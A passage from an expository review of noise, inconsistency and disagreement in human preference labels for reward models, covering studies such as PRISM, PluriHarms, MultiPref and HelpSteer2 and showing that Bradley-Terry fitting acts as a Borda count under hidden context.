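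SelectiveRM still needs an overall noise rate. It worked best when the fraction to match was about one minus the share of bad labels. The researchers knew that share because they had added the errors themselves. They chose the three datasets because Cleanlab had flagged so little in them, and didn't train on HH-RLHF or SHP, where a method for handling real noise would be most useful. Their theoretical guarantee also covers only the examples the method keeps, so it wouldn't apply to long technical answers if those were mostly what the method discarded.

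Similar responses can also deserve different scores. One summary of the wedding post from the previous section gives the woman a doubt she never expressed. A version without that clause would probably have almost the same embedding, but a careful labeler should score the two differently, and the method could mistake the careful rating for an outlier. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent with their neighbors than wrong labels are. When labelers make the same mistake on a whole class of similar responses, the few correct labels disagree with their neighbors and look like noise.

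## When one person's judgments are inconsistent

A labeler who picks response A on Monday and B on Friday may have no settled preference, in which case there is no true label to recover. Correcting a flipped label makes sense when the labeler preferred A and the record shows B. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether labelers have settled preferences before deciding how to combine different people's labels. They take their categories from sixty years of research on unstable survey answers and look for them in two datasets of human ratings.

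### Why people contradict themselves

Some contradictions are slips, the random errors described in the previous section. Others occur because the person misread the task, for instance by scoring how much they agreed with the user instead of how well the AI system answered. Misreadings call for clearer instructions rather than more labels. Ghafouri and colleagues classify both slips and misreadings as measurement artifacts.

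A labeler may also form the preference on the spot. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no complete ranking of the options, so they build a judgment from whatever considerations come to mind. In a 1971 study he co-authored, people chose one gamble over another but bid more for the one they had turned down. In the wedding post example from the first section, a labeler who had just caught a factual error elsewhere might choose the accurate summary, then choose the fuller one a day later. These choices show that the labeler cares about both accuracy and completeness, but not how much weight each gets.

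Some people answer without having any preference. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was low, and Ghafouri and colleagues describe the answers as essentially random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Results change a lot when a survey adds a "don't know" option.

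When a labeler has no real preference between two responses (a non-attitude), guessing at random does little harm, because the guesses pull the difference between the responses' scores toward zero, as they should. A labeler who instead falls back on a habit, such as choosing the longer response, does more harm because the reward model can learn the habit.

The rate at which labelers agree with themselves doesn't show whether they are choosing against their preferences by mistake or guessing because they have none. Suppose they see every pair twice and make the same choice 82% of the time. That would happen if they had a preference on every pair and slipped independently 10% of the time, since $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. It would also happen if they never slipped but had no preference on 36% of the pairs and guessed on those. Showing each pair a third time doesn't help, because both explanations predict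 three matching answers 73% of the time. Showing it a fourth time does help, because slips would produce a two-two split on about 5% of pairs, and guessing on 13.5%.

### Two scores for the same text

People rarely answer the same question twice in a preference dataset, let alone four times. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched for near-repeats in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, 1,500 people scored language models' responses in conversations. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans scored 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful answer would be.

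The researchers compared prompts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts. They kept pairs that the same person had scored and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody saw a prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart, about one standard deviation of the observed differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

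The threshold is less demanding than it looks for PRISM. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that didn't show people the number, so anyone trying to repeat a score had to do it by eye.

The PRISM rate is also uncertain. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 similar pairs at the same 0.9 threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent. They probably matched only the prompts to get this larger count. PRISM participants scored up to four models' responses to their opening message, so many of these pairs would be different answers to one prompt, which people can reasonably score differently. The paper's claim that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs may also result from matching only the prompts. Even among the 136 pairs behind the lower figure, only 65 had identical responses.

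When the model also had to be the same, 44 cases remained, in which the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave an accurate explanation of geocaching 89 one time and 15 another. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same rater.

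Ghafouri and colleagues used their judgment to classify 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a real but unsettled preference. If they couldn't think of a reason to prefer one score over another, as with the greeting, they inferred that the rater had no preference. If the response could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive, they inferred that the preference was constructed. They cite the strong link between content and category as support for their scheme, but they had assigned the categories largely by content. A score of 15 for a good explanation of geocaching could just as easily be a slip.

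The sample also can't show how often people contradict themselves, because it contains only contradictions. Some pairs of scores may also have been given at the same time. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that after the opening turn, participants saw two responses sampled from the same model. If the model produced the same short reply twice, they would have scored two copies together. One of the 44 cases is a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", which clearly comes from the middle of a conversation. Its scores were 100 and 50, and the rater may have scored one copy and left the other near the middle. Scoring identical replies differently at the same time is still odd, but it is weak evidence about whether preferences last.

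### The same request in different words

PluriHarms allowed a test of whether wording affects harm scores. Seven pairs of prompts passed the similarity threshold. The researchers judged three pairs to be the same request in different words and expected equal scores within each pair. In the other four, they judged one prompt more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail.

| Subject of the two prompts | Expected scores | Average scores | Raters who strongly contradicted this |
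|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Equal | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | Equal | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Defeating a reactor's safety systems | Equal | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Gaining children's trust online | First higher | 85.9 and 79.5 | 3.0% |
| Student records at a school | Second higher | 28.4 and 51.1 | 7.4% |
| Cruelty to a cat | Second higher | 68.2 and 74.2 | 10.0% |
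| Objects used for self-injury | Second higher | 63.1 and 68.4 | 11.2% |

An observation counts as strongly inconsistent if the ratings differ by more than 30 points on an equal pair, or by more than 15 points in the wrong direction on any other pair. Of the 673 observations, 11.6% were strongly inconsistent. The most extreme rater gave one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0.

Raters scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher on average, either because the wording shifted many people's scores in the same direction, which would be a shared error, or because the prompts aren't equivalent. The app pair is better evidence that individual raters are inconsistent, because the averages almost match but more than a fifth of raters gave the two prompts scores over 30 points apart.

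Even there, it is debatable whether the prompts are equivalent. The first app prompt is about finding weaknesses "without exploiting them", and the researchers treated that phrase as surface wording. But in the self-injury pair, they treated a similar reassurance, that the user wants to avoid the risks, as a good reason for a lower score. One researcher made all of these decisions. A follow-up survey adds little because it tested two reworded pairs on only 15 people. About 13% of them changed a score by 15 points or more.

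The four unequal pairs also undermine the 35.7% figure, which counts every difference of 15 points or more, including those the researchers expected. By the researchers' own classification, in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as they should have. Without those, the rate falls to about 20%. The dataset contains similar prompts with different levels of harm because Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each seed prompt, from harmless to plainly harmful, and allowed up to two from the same seed into the final set.

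### Strict raters look more consistent

Ghafouri and colleagues' most consequential claim is that inconsistency biases harm labels. To test it they used a different measure, computed for each rater on each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with at least five prompts:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of the rater's scores drawn at random}}$$

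Most raters' ratios averaged below 1, so their scores varied less within a theme than across random prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave prompts harm scores 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half did, and a rater's ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with their average harm score. The researchers conclude that unstable raters are systematically more permissive.

But this ratio doesn't measure contradictions, because the prompts within a theme range from innocent to dangerous by design. Someone who gives a low score to a question about legal gun purchases and a high score to a request for help with smuggling is distinguishing between them, yet the spread in their scores counts as inconsistency under this ratio.

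The top of the scale creates another problem, because strict raters have less room to vary. Take two people who judge ten prompts identically, except that the strict one adds 30 points and can't go above 100. The lenient rater gives 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90. The strict rater gives 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and then 100 three times. If the five worst prompts form a theme, the lenient rater's ratio is 0.27 and the strict rater's is 0.12. The strict rater looks more than twice as consistent, although neither has contradicted themselves. (In a theme made of the five mild prompts the strict rater would look less consistent, so the overall effect depends on the mix of themes.)

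Some of the 13-point gap could be an artifact of the scale. Dividing by each rater's own baseline corrects for people who use a narrow part of the scale for everything, but not for scores that bunch near 100 in the worst themes. The analyses in the appendices don't rule this out. They cover other thresholds for the paired scores and demographic or psychological traits that might predict the ratio (almost none did), but they include no comparison of raters with similar average scores and no repeat of the analysis without scores near 100.

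Removing the less consistent half of the raters would shift the overall average rating by about 6.6 points. According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but that figure is the gap between the averages of the more and less consistent halves.

The claim that filtering reverses 18.6% of majority harm verdicts has a similar problem. It comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. According to the appendix, using only the more consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 prompts (11.3% of 150), and using only the less consistent raters reversed it on 11. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7% of 150, which may be where the 18.6% comes from, unless the simulation covered fewer than 150 prompts.

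The reversals don't show that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. Any filter that keeps the stricter raters will reverse the verdict on some borderline prompts, and PluriHarms was designed to include many such prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether filtering or weighting by these measures improves a reward model.

### Inattention and a better test

Inattention could also explain the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and score clear-cut items consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. The first point is partly convincing for PluriHarms. Li and colleagues excluded the eight of 108 raters who failed any of three attention checks, and the rest gave unmistakably harmful prompts an average of 92 and harmless ones 7. But the median rater spent 65 minutes on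 the prompts and a long questionnaire, and three checks won't catch someone whose attention lapses on a single prompt. The greeting and the other identical texts come from PRISM, which these checks don't cover.

The researchers also argue that a richer statistical model of noise wouldn't solve this problem, because no single noise model can treat both non-attitudes and constructed preferences correctly. They say a non-attitude contains nothing to recover, while a constructed preference does if the wording stays fixed. The argument seems right in principle, but it helps a developer only if someone can tell the two apart in practice.

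Most reward models learn from comparisons rather than ratings. A person whose standards drift during the day may score the same response 87 and then 54 while still preferring it to the same alternative, but a shift of only five points can reverse a choice between two close responses. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgment in *Peering Through Preferences* and found that the order implied by people's ratings disagreed with their direct choices in 58% of comparisons. The 58% includes cases where two responses were rated equally but one was chosen over the other, and it may include differences between people. Still, people gave higher ratings to denser responses but favored accuracy when comparing two side by side, so, like the gamblers, they seem to have weighed things differently depending on how they were asked.

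In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people each make 20 choices between two responses. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the rejected response on the next screen, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. In 91% of the 200 swaps, they did not object. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet.

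Wu takes this as evidence that people construct preferences. It also suggests that asking labelers for written reasons is a poor check on their labels. But participants saw the swapped response alone, and some may have noticed the swap without saying so. The recorded label would be unreliable if participants chose differently when they saw the original pair again, and the experiment doesn't show that they would.

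If people waver mostly on close pairs, experiments that flip labels uniformly at random may understate the damage. Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of HH-RLHF pairs with the smallest score gaps, and a small reward model trained on the altered labels ranked 40% of test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels. When a random 30% were reversed instead, the rankings differed on only 20% of test pairs. But Wu reversed all of the close pairs, and a wavering labeler would reverse only about half of them.

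Repeating comparisons would test a labeler's consistency more directly. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% adds only \$250 to a \$5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which would identify someone who guesses throughout but little else. With 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points for a labeler whose true self-agreement is 82%.

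### Cyclic preferences

A labeler can make the same choice every time a pair is repeated and still have preferences that a reward model can't represent with one score per response. Suppose the labeler judges responses on accuracy, brevity and warmth, and prefers whichever response wins on two of the three. The order from best to worst is A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on brevity; and C, A, B on warmth. The labeler then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

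No set of scores can represent this cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If the data contain each comparison equally often, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. The model then gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of winning, although the labeler's choices are completely predictable. If the data contain fewer comparisons of C with A than of the other pairs, A gets the highest score. A policy trained on that score would learn to produce A, even though the labeler would choose C over it every time. A model that takes both responses as input and predicts the winner can represent the cycle, but its predictions don't determine which response the policy should produce.

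A single cycle in a labeler's choices may come from random mistakes rather than cyclic preferences. Someone with a clear ranking who slips on 10% of comparisons will produce a cycle on 9% of triples, and someone who guesses at random will produce one on 25%. To conclude that the preferences are cyclic, a researcher would need to see the same cycle recur when the labeler judges the same three pairs again.

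The usual ways of collecting preferences can't show that a labeler's preferences are cyclic. Ratings can't form a cycle because each response gets a number, and the ranked batches that the InstructGPT labelers produced can't form one either. Separate comparisons can reveal a cycle only if the same person judges all three pairs. The evidence that labelers have cyclic preferences is therefore indirect. The gambling experiments and the mismatch that Bansal and colleagues found suggest that people change how they weigh different qualities when the question changes. This makes cycles plausible where those qualities conflict, but it doesn't show how common they are.

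## Disagreement between people

Suppose 1,000 people each judge the same pair of responses once, and 700 choose A. Each person might choose A about 70% of the time if asked repeatedly, or 700 might always choose A and the other 300 always choose B. The best-fitting score gap is 0.85 in both cases, but it describes individual people's preferences only in the first. In the second, a policy that learns to produce A always gives 300 people the response they like less.

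One label per person can't show which case is real. In both cases, each label has a 70% chance of being A and different people's labels are independent, so even a million labels would look the same. They would also look the same if 400 people always chose A and the other 600 had no preference and flipped a coin.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out everything that a given split leaves open. If a choice of A counts as +1, a choice of B as −1 and "no preference" as 0, the average answer, $\mu$, is 0.40 for a 70 to 30 split. Two other quantities are unknown: $\alpha$, the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the labeler could say so, and $\tau$, the variance between people's average answers, which measures how much of the disagreement lasts. The split implies only that $\alpha\le 1-\mu=0.6$ and $\tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2=0.84-\alpha$, and every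 combination within those limits produces the same labels.

Researchers can remove the ambiguity by asking the same person to judge the same pair again and by offering a "no preference" button.

| What lies behind the 70 to 30 split | Two different people disagree | One person contradicts themselves | "No preference" answers, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0% |
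| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always choose A, 60% have no preference | 42% | 30% | 60% |

The first two columns of percentages always differ by $\tau/2$, so repeats show how much disagreement is lasting. The button is for finding out whether the people who waver are torn or indifferent, which repeats don't show.

Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on data simulated from their own model, with 512 one-off labels per pair, whereas real datasets have between one and five. A developer could still estimate the difference between the two disagreement rates for a whole dataset by averaging over many pairs. If two labelers disagree on 27% of pairs and each contradicts themselves on 18% of repeats, lasting differences between them account for 9 of the 27 percentage points.

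The method assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. Someone who picked an answer at random and repeats it from memory will appear to have a firm preference. As the researchers acknowledge, a lasting difference between people also need not be a difference in values. A labeler who misreads the same kind of table every time will give consistent answers too.

### What people disagree about

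Collecting several labels per pair at least shows where people differ, even if no one labels the same pair twice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Diverging Preferences*) released the individual labels for two datasets that had previously included only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between two responses' ratings as a preference.

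A pair counted as divided if people disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one person on each side thought their choice was significantly better. Cohen's kappa, weighted to penalize large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 excluded samples with high disagreement, so a developer who trained on it would have seen less disagreement than there was among the labelers.

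The researchers then read samples of divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories.

| Cause of disagreement | What divides people | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The responses take the request in different, valid ways | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
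| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a request raises a safety concern | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the system should say it can't do something | 4% | 4% |
| Complying against refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusing against refusing | How to decline or push back | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | Whether people notice a mistake, and how much they mind | 14% | 24% |

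The columns add up to 161% and 162% because one pair can have several causes. The researchers developed the categories on only 100 pairs from each dataset and checked them on 50 more, so a share of 20% has a margin of error of between six and eleven points. They also sometimes disagreed about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

Four of the ten causes of disagreement concern refusals. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response rejects the idea while the other offers suggestions. Disagreements over two responses that both refuse are more common in the sample. For example, when a prompt asks why Latinos are privileged, one response says that anyone can be privileged or oppressed, and the other apologizes and corrects the premise. People who agree that the question deserves pushback can still disagree about the tone. HelpSteer2 has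 almost no disagreement over refusals, probably because of its prompts. MultiPref includes some prompts that Anthropic had collected to study harmful requests.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors", and that over 75% of it involves things like length, complexity or an unclear request. Their results don't fully support this, because the categories include mistakes in the responses but not mistakes by the labelers. In a MultiPref example about necklaces, one answer has 356 words and the other 53. If a labeler misclicked on a pair like that, a reader looking for a reason would attribute the disagreement to verbosity. To show that length caused the disagreement, the researchers would have needed to check how often responses differ as much in length when people agree.

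The amount of disagreement also doesn't show whether labelers are making random errors or have different preferences. If every pair had a right answer and four labelers each missed it 12% of the time at random, about 40% of pairs would have at least one dissenter. Still, the list makes a purely random explanation hard to believe. People differ about how long an answer should be, and there is no reason to think paid labelers are an exception.

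### How reward models score divided pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when people are split between them. Zhang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models based on Llama 3 and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart, on average, when no labeler had rejected the majority's choice. The average gap was 1.22 on divided pairs, 1.34 on the strongly divided ones, and 0.86 on pairs that most labelers had called a tie.

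The model could therefore partly recognize ties, but not strong disagreement. This is probably because people need a conspicuous difference between responses to disagree strongly, such as 300 extra words, and that same difference leads the model to favor the response the majority prefers.

Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice made all the score gaps smaller but didn't help to tell divided pairs from agreed ones. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Using a small score gap as the sign of division gave an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

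Their alternative gives each response a distribution of scores, with a mean and a standard deviation. The model treats a difference of less than 0.5 between two scores as a tie and one above 1.5 as a strong preference. Suppose A's score is on average 0.5 above B's. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that about 95% of people will call the pair a tie or slightly prefer A. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 31% will strongly prefer A and 16% will strongly prefer B. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until these predicted shares match the labels that people gave. The model predicts disagreement over a pair when the standard deviations are large compared with the gap between the means.

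On MultiPref this raised the AUROC from 0.458 to 0.615, with no loss of accuracy in predicting individual choices. On HelpSteer2 the best result came from a related model that predicts how many people will give each of the five ratings. It raised the AUROC from 0.489 to 0.648 but lost about two points of accuracy. The improvement is about 0.16 on both datasets, though part of it only brings the baseline up to chance (0.5). A detector that ranks a divided pair above an agreed one 62 to 65% of the time can help people choose which pairs to look at, but it is too weak to use for automatically leaving pairs out of training.

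Labeling with a language model doesn't avoid the problem. In the same study, a language-model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When people were split over whether the system should comply or refuse, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Such labels contain a fairly consistent policy on refusals that nobody chose, and they don't show that people disagreed.

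### Where disagreement is error

Developers usually treat disagreement between labelers as noise, which is correct for some questions. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes these questions with an objective model, in which every label is an imperfect reading of one underlying truth. For example, one MultiPref prompt asks for three times nine minus seven. If one response says 20 and another says 21, a vote for 21 is a mistake. If labelers make such mistakes independently and are right more often than not, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be right, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. Discarding the minority votes does no harm, because the people who cast them would presumably also prefer the right answer.

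*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared highly educated in-house labelers, who had gone through several rounds of training, with labelers hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of responses covering general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics, rating the first response as better, worse or the same. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. Excluding ties, the figures were 77% and 6.5%.

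In the remaining quarter of pairs, only one group saw a difference. An interface that forced a choice would have turned many of these partial disagreements into opposite labels, making the two groups look further apart than they were. When both groups picked a winner, they agreed about 92% of the time (77 out of every 83.5). The study doesn't show that the trained group was right, because nobody checked its verdicts against known answers.

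Yan and colleagues also report that AI labelers matched the experts only 64% of the time, and present this as a drop from 70%. But the AI comparison used 85 pairs picked mainly because the experts and outsiders had disagreed on them. On these hard cases, the AI labels agreed with the experts more often than with the outsiders, whom they matched just 44% of the time, so the drop does not show that the AI did worse than humans.

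### Where disagreement is information

Another MultiPref prompt asks for a refried-beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". If 70% of people prefer one poem and 30% prefer the other, the 30% haven't made a mistake. Collecting more votes would give a more precise estimate of how common each preference is, but it wouldn't show that either poem is correct. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* calls this the subjective model, in which each label is a valid judgment and labels vary because people in the population differ.

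Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that ordinary RLHF loses information whenever a question has more than one good answer. They turned topics from Malaysian online discussions about religion, language, work and government into prompts, and three AI models each wrote one response to every prompt. Twenty Malaysian participants marked responses as acceptable or not and explained why. The final data cover 107 prompts, with three participants judging all three responses to each. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three participants, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one acceptable response.

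Participants accepted 65% of all responses (625 of 963). If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses with majority support. The headline figure therefore reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and doesn't show that the responses appealed to different cultural viewpoints. On a stricter count, 21.5% of prompts had at least two responses that all three participants accepted, against about 18% expected by chance, but with 107 prompts that is a difference of only three or four prompts.

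In 70% of cases, the participant accepted more than one response, which doesn't show disagreement with anyone else. The study is therefore better evidence for the hidden ties in the third row of the first table than for groups with opposing preferences. A reward model also wouldn't necessarily discard the runner-up, since two equally popular responses get similar scores.

The written explanations are more persuasive. On a question about using the Malay language in a private company, all three participants accepted practical advice about corporate norms. Two also accepted a response about the tension between national identity and business practice, because it explained why the question is sensitive. The two responses serve different purposes, so neither is a worse version of the other.

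### Telling them apart

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) suggests placing each labeling task on a spectrum between noise, which comes from slips and unclear guidelines, and signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experiences. This works for a project that asks one kind of question. But a chat dataset can include both arithmetic and nonsense poetry, so a single rule for handling disagreement will be wrong for some items.

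Labelers can disagree about a question that looks factual without any of them being wrong. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Someone from Sabah who prefers "1963" isn't making an error, though "1975" would be wrong wherever the labeler lived. If labelers voted between 1957 and 1963, the result would depend on where most of them live.

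A reasonable test is whether the disagreement persists after people check the facts and hear each other's reasons. The summarization researchers resolved most of their disagreements by discussing the pairs. Discussion probably wouldn't resolve a disagreement about how long an answer should be. Discussing every pair is too expensive, but developers could discuss a sample to estimate roughly how much of each kind of disagreement they have.

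### When a steady minority looks unreliable

Methods that infer a labeler's reliability from agreement, such as RE-PO, treat every disagreement as a labeling error. This can be badly wrong when labelers' preferences consistently differ. Suppose seven labelers always prefer the short answer, three always prefer the detailed one, and none of them ever mislabels a pair. A model fitted to their labels gives the short answers a 70% chance of being better. If everyone starts with a reliability of 0.9, RE-PO's formula then lowers the minority's reliability to 0.79 and raises the majority's to 0.95.

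Refitting the model with these weights raises the short answers' chance to 73%. This lowers the three dissenters' estimated reliability to 0.59 in the next round, then 0.25, then 0.03. At that point the method treats their labels as reliably backwards, even though all three people were perfectly consistent, and counts them as votes for the short answers, which now have 99% support.

The effect is much smaller if the minority disagrees only occasionally. When length decides one pair in five and everyone agrees on the rest, the same calculation gives the three labelers a reliability above 0.95, and their votes on length count almost fully. The people most at risk of having their votes discounted are those who disagree with the majority on many kinds of question.

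This could matter for the results on MultiPref, where RE-PO gave most labelers a reliability near 1 and a few a much lower one. Verbosity is the most common source of disagreement in that dataset, so some of the low scorers may have been careful people who like long answers. Showing labelers the same pair more than once would help distinguish these people from careless labelers, who would contradict themselves. A developer could then reduce a labeler's weight for inconsistency rather than for disagreeing with everyone else.

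## What a single reward score does with divided preferences

A reward model outputs one score per response, so even a developer who gives every careful labeler full weight has to combine their preferences. If seven labelers like short answers and three like detailed ones, the model can't score an answer differently for each group, because its input doesn't include who is judging. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the labeler is, whether their attention lapsed, and whether they were told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness.

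Fitting a Bradley-Terry model combines judgments from all these contexts using a voting rule called the Borda count, whether or not the developer meant to choose a voting rule.

### Why the scores follow a Borda count

Suppose labelers compare every pair of responses to a prompt equally often, and we have unlimited labels. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of labels that favor $a$ over $b$. The Borda total of $a$ is the sum of $p(a,b)$ over all other responses $b$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses in the order of their Borda totals.

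The proof uses the fact that at the minimum of the loss, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference. For response $a$, this condition works out as

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$$

The right side is $a$'s Borda total, and the left side is the total that the model predicts. The model therefore gets each response's total exactly right, though it can be wrong about individual pairs. Now suppose $a$ has a higher score than $b$. The model then predicts that $a$ does better than $b$ against every other response, and that $a$ beats $b$ more than half the time. So $a$ has the larger predicted total, and therefore the larger actual one. Equal scores give equal totals by the same reasoning, so the two orders always match. (If one response wins every comparison, its best score is infinite. A small penalty on large scores fixes this without changing the order.)

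With only two responses, the Borda count is the same as majority rule. With more, it depends on where each response falls in each person's ranking. If people always choose the response they value more, a response that someone finds slightly better than all the others adds as much to the total as one that person finds far better than the others.

Real datasets don't meet the theorem's conditions. Most prompts come with only one or two compared pairs, and the model fills in the rest from similar prompts. Some kinds of response also appear more often than others. If the two responses in each pair are drawn independently, the theorem still holds, but comparisons with common responses count for more in the total. The Borda count is therefore a good but inexact guide to what a reward model does with divided preferences.

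### When the ranking matches average benefit

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores rank responses by their average benefit to people when hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every response. In their theorem, a response's value to a person is its average value plus a random deviation. The deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every response, such as the same bell curve. A response with a higher average is then preferred more often over any given alternative, so it also has a higher Borda total.

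The condition fails when a response matters much more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its users, most of whom come from high-income families. The chatbot could mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of benefit from hearing about the grant, because it wastes their time, and 20% gain 10. The average benefit of mentioning it is $0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times10=+1.2$. But 80% of students prefer an answer that leaves it out, so the fitted score for that answer is higher by $\log 4$, or 1.39. A policy trained on that score would learn not to mention the grant.

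The ranking can also go wrong when everyone wants the same thing and most labels on every pair are correct. Suppose a user asks why a program crashes. Response A finds the real cause, but few labelers can follow the explanation. Response B suggests a plausible partial fix, and response C is about a different program. A is the best response and C is the worst. Labelers are close to guessing whenever A is involved, so they choose it over B in 55% of labels and over C in the same share. They always choose B over C.

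| Response | Share won against A | Share won against B | Share won against C | Borda total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.52 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 | 0 |

B gets the top score because it wins so reliably against C. The fitted model gives B a 63% chance of beating A, although labelers chose A 55% of the time. Comparing every pair equally often prevented ranking errors when all labels had the same chance of flipping, but it doesn't help here because all the errors are in comparisons that involve A.

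Without C in the comparisons, A would have ranked first. The order of the two good responses therefore depends on whether the dataset contains a bad one.

Differences in taste can produce the same pattern even when annotators make no mistakes. In the example that Siththaranjan and colleagues use for their proof, 60% of people value one response at 10 and the rest value it at 0, for an average of 6. The learned reward ranks it below a response with an average of 2.8, even though the majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair.

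Near-copies of a response can also change which response wins. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and the dataset includes a copy of B with a typo, which everyone ranks just below B. A's total is now $0.6+0.6=1.2$ and B's is $0.4+1=1.4$, so the minority's favorite wins. This could easily happen when a language model writes the responses, since it often produces several versions of the same answer. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes earlier work that reweights the Bradley-Terry loss to make it robust to near-copies.

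### What comparisons can't reveal

A better algorithm can't always recover average benefit from the same labels. In the grant example, suppose low-income students gain 3 units instead of 10. The average benefit of mentioning the grant is then $-0.2$, so silence is better. The labels don't change, because 80% of students prefer silence in both cases. Any method that relies on those labels alone has to give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove with a similar example that no deterministic method can always rank responses by average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons.

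Asking people how much they benefit would solve this in principle. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to such ratings by least squares learns the average benefit. But people would have to use a common scale, and PRISM participants didn't rate even identical texts consistently. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

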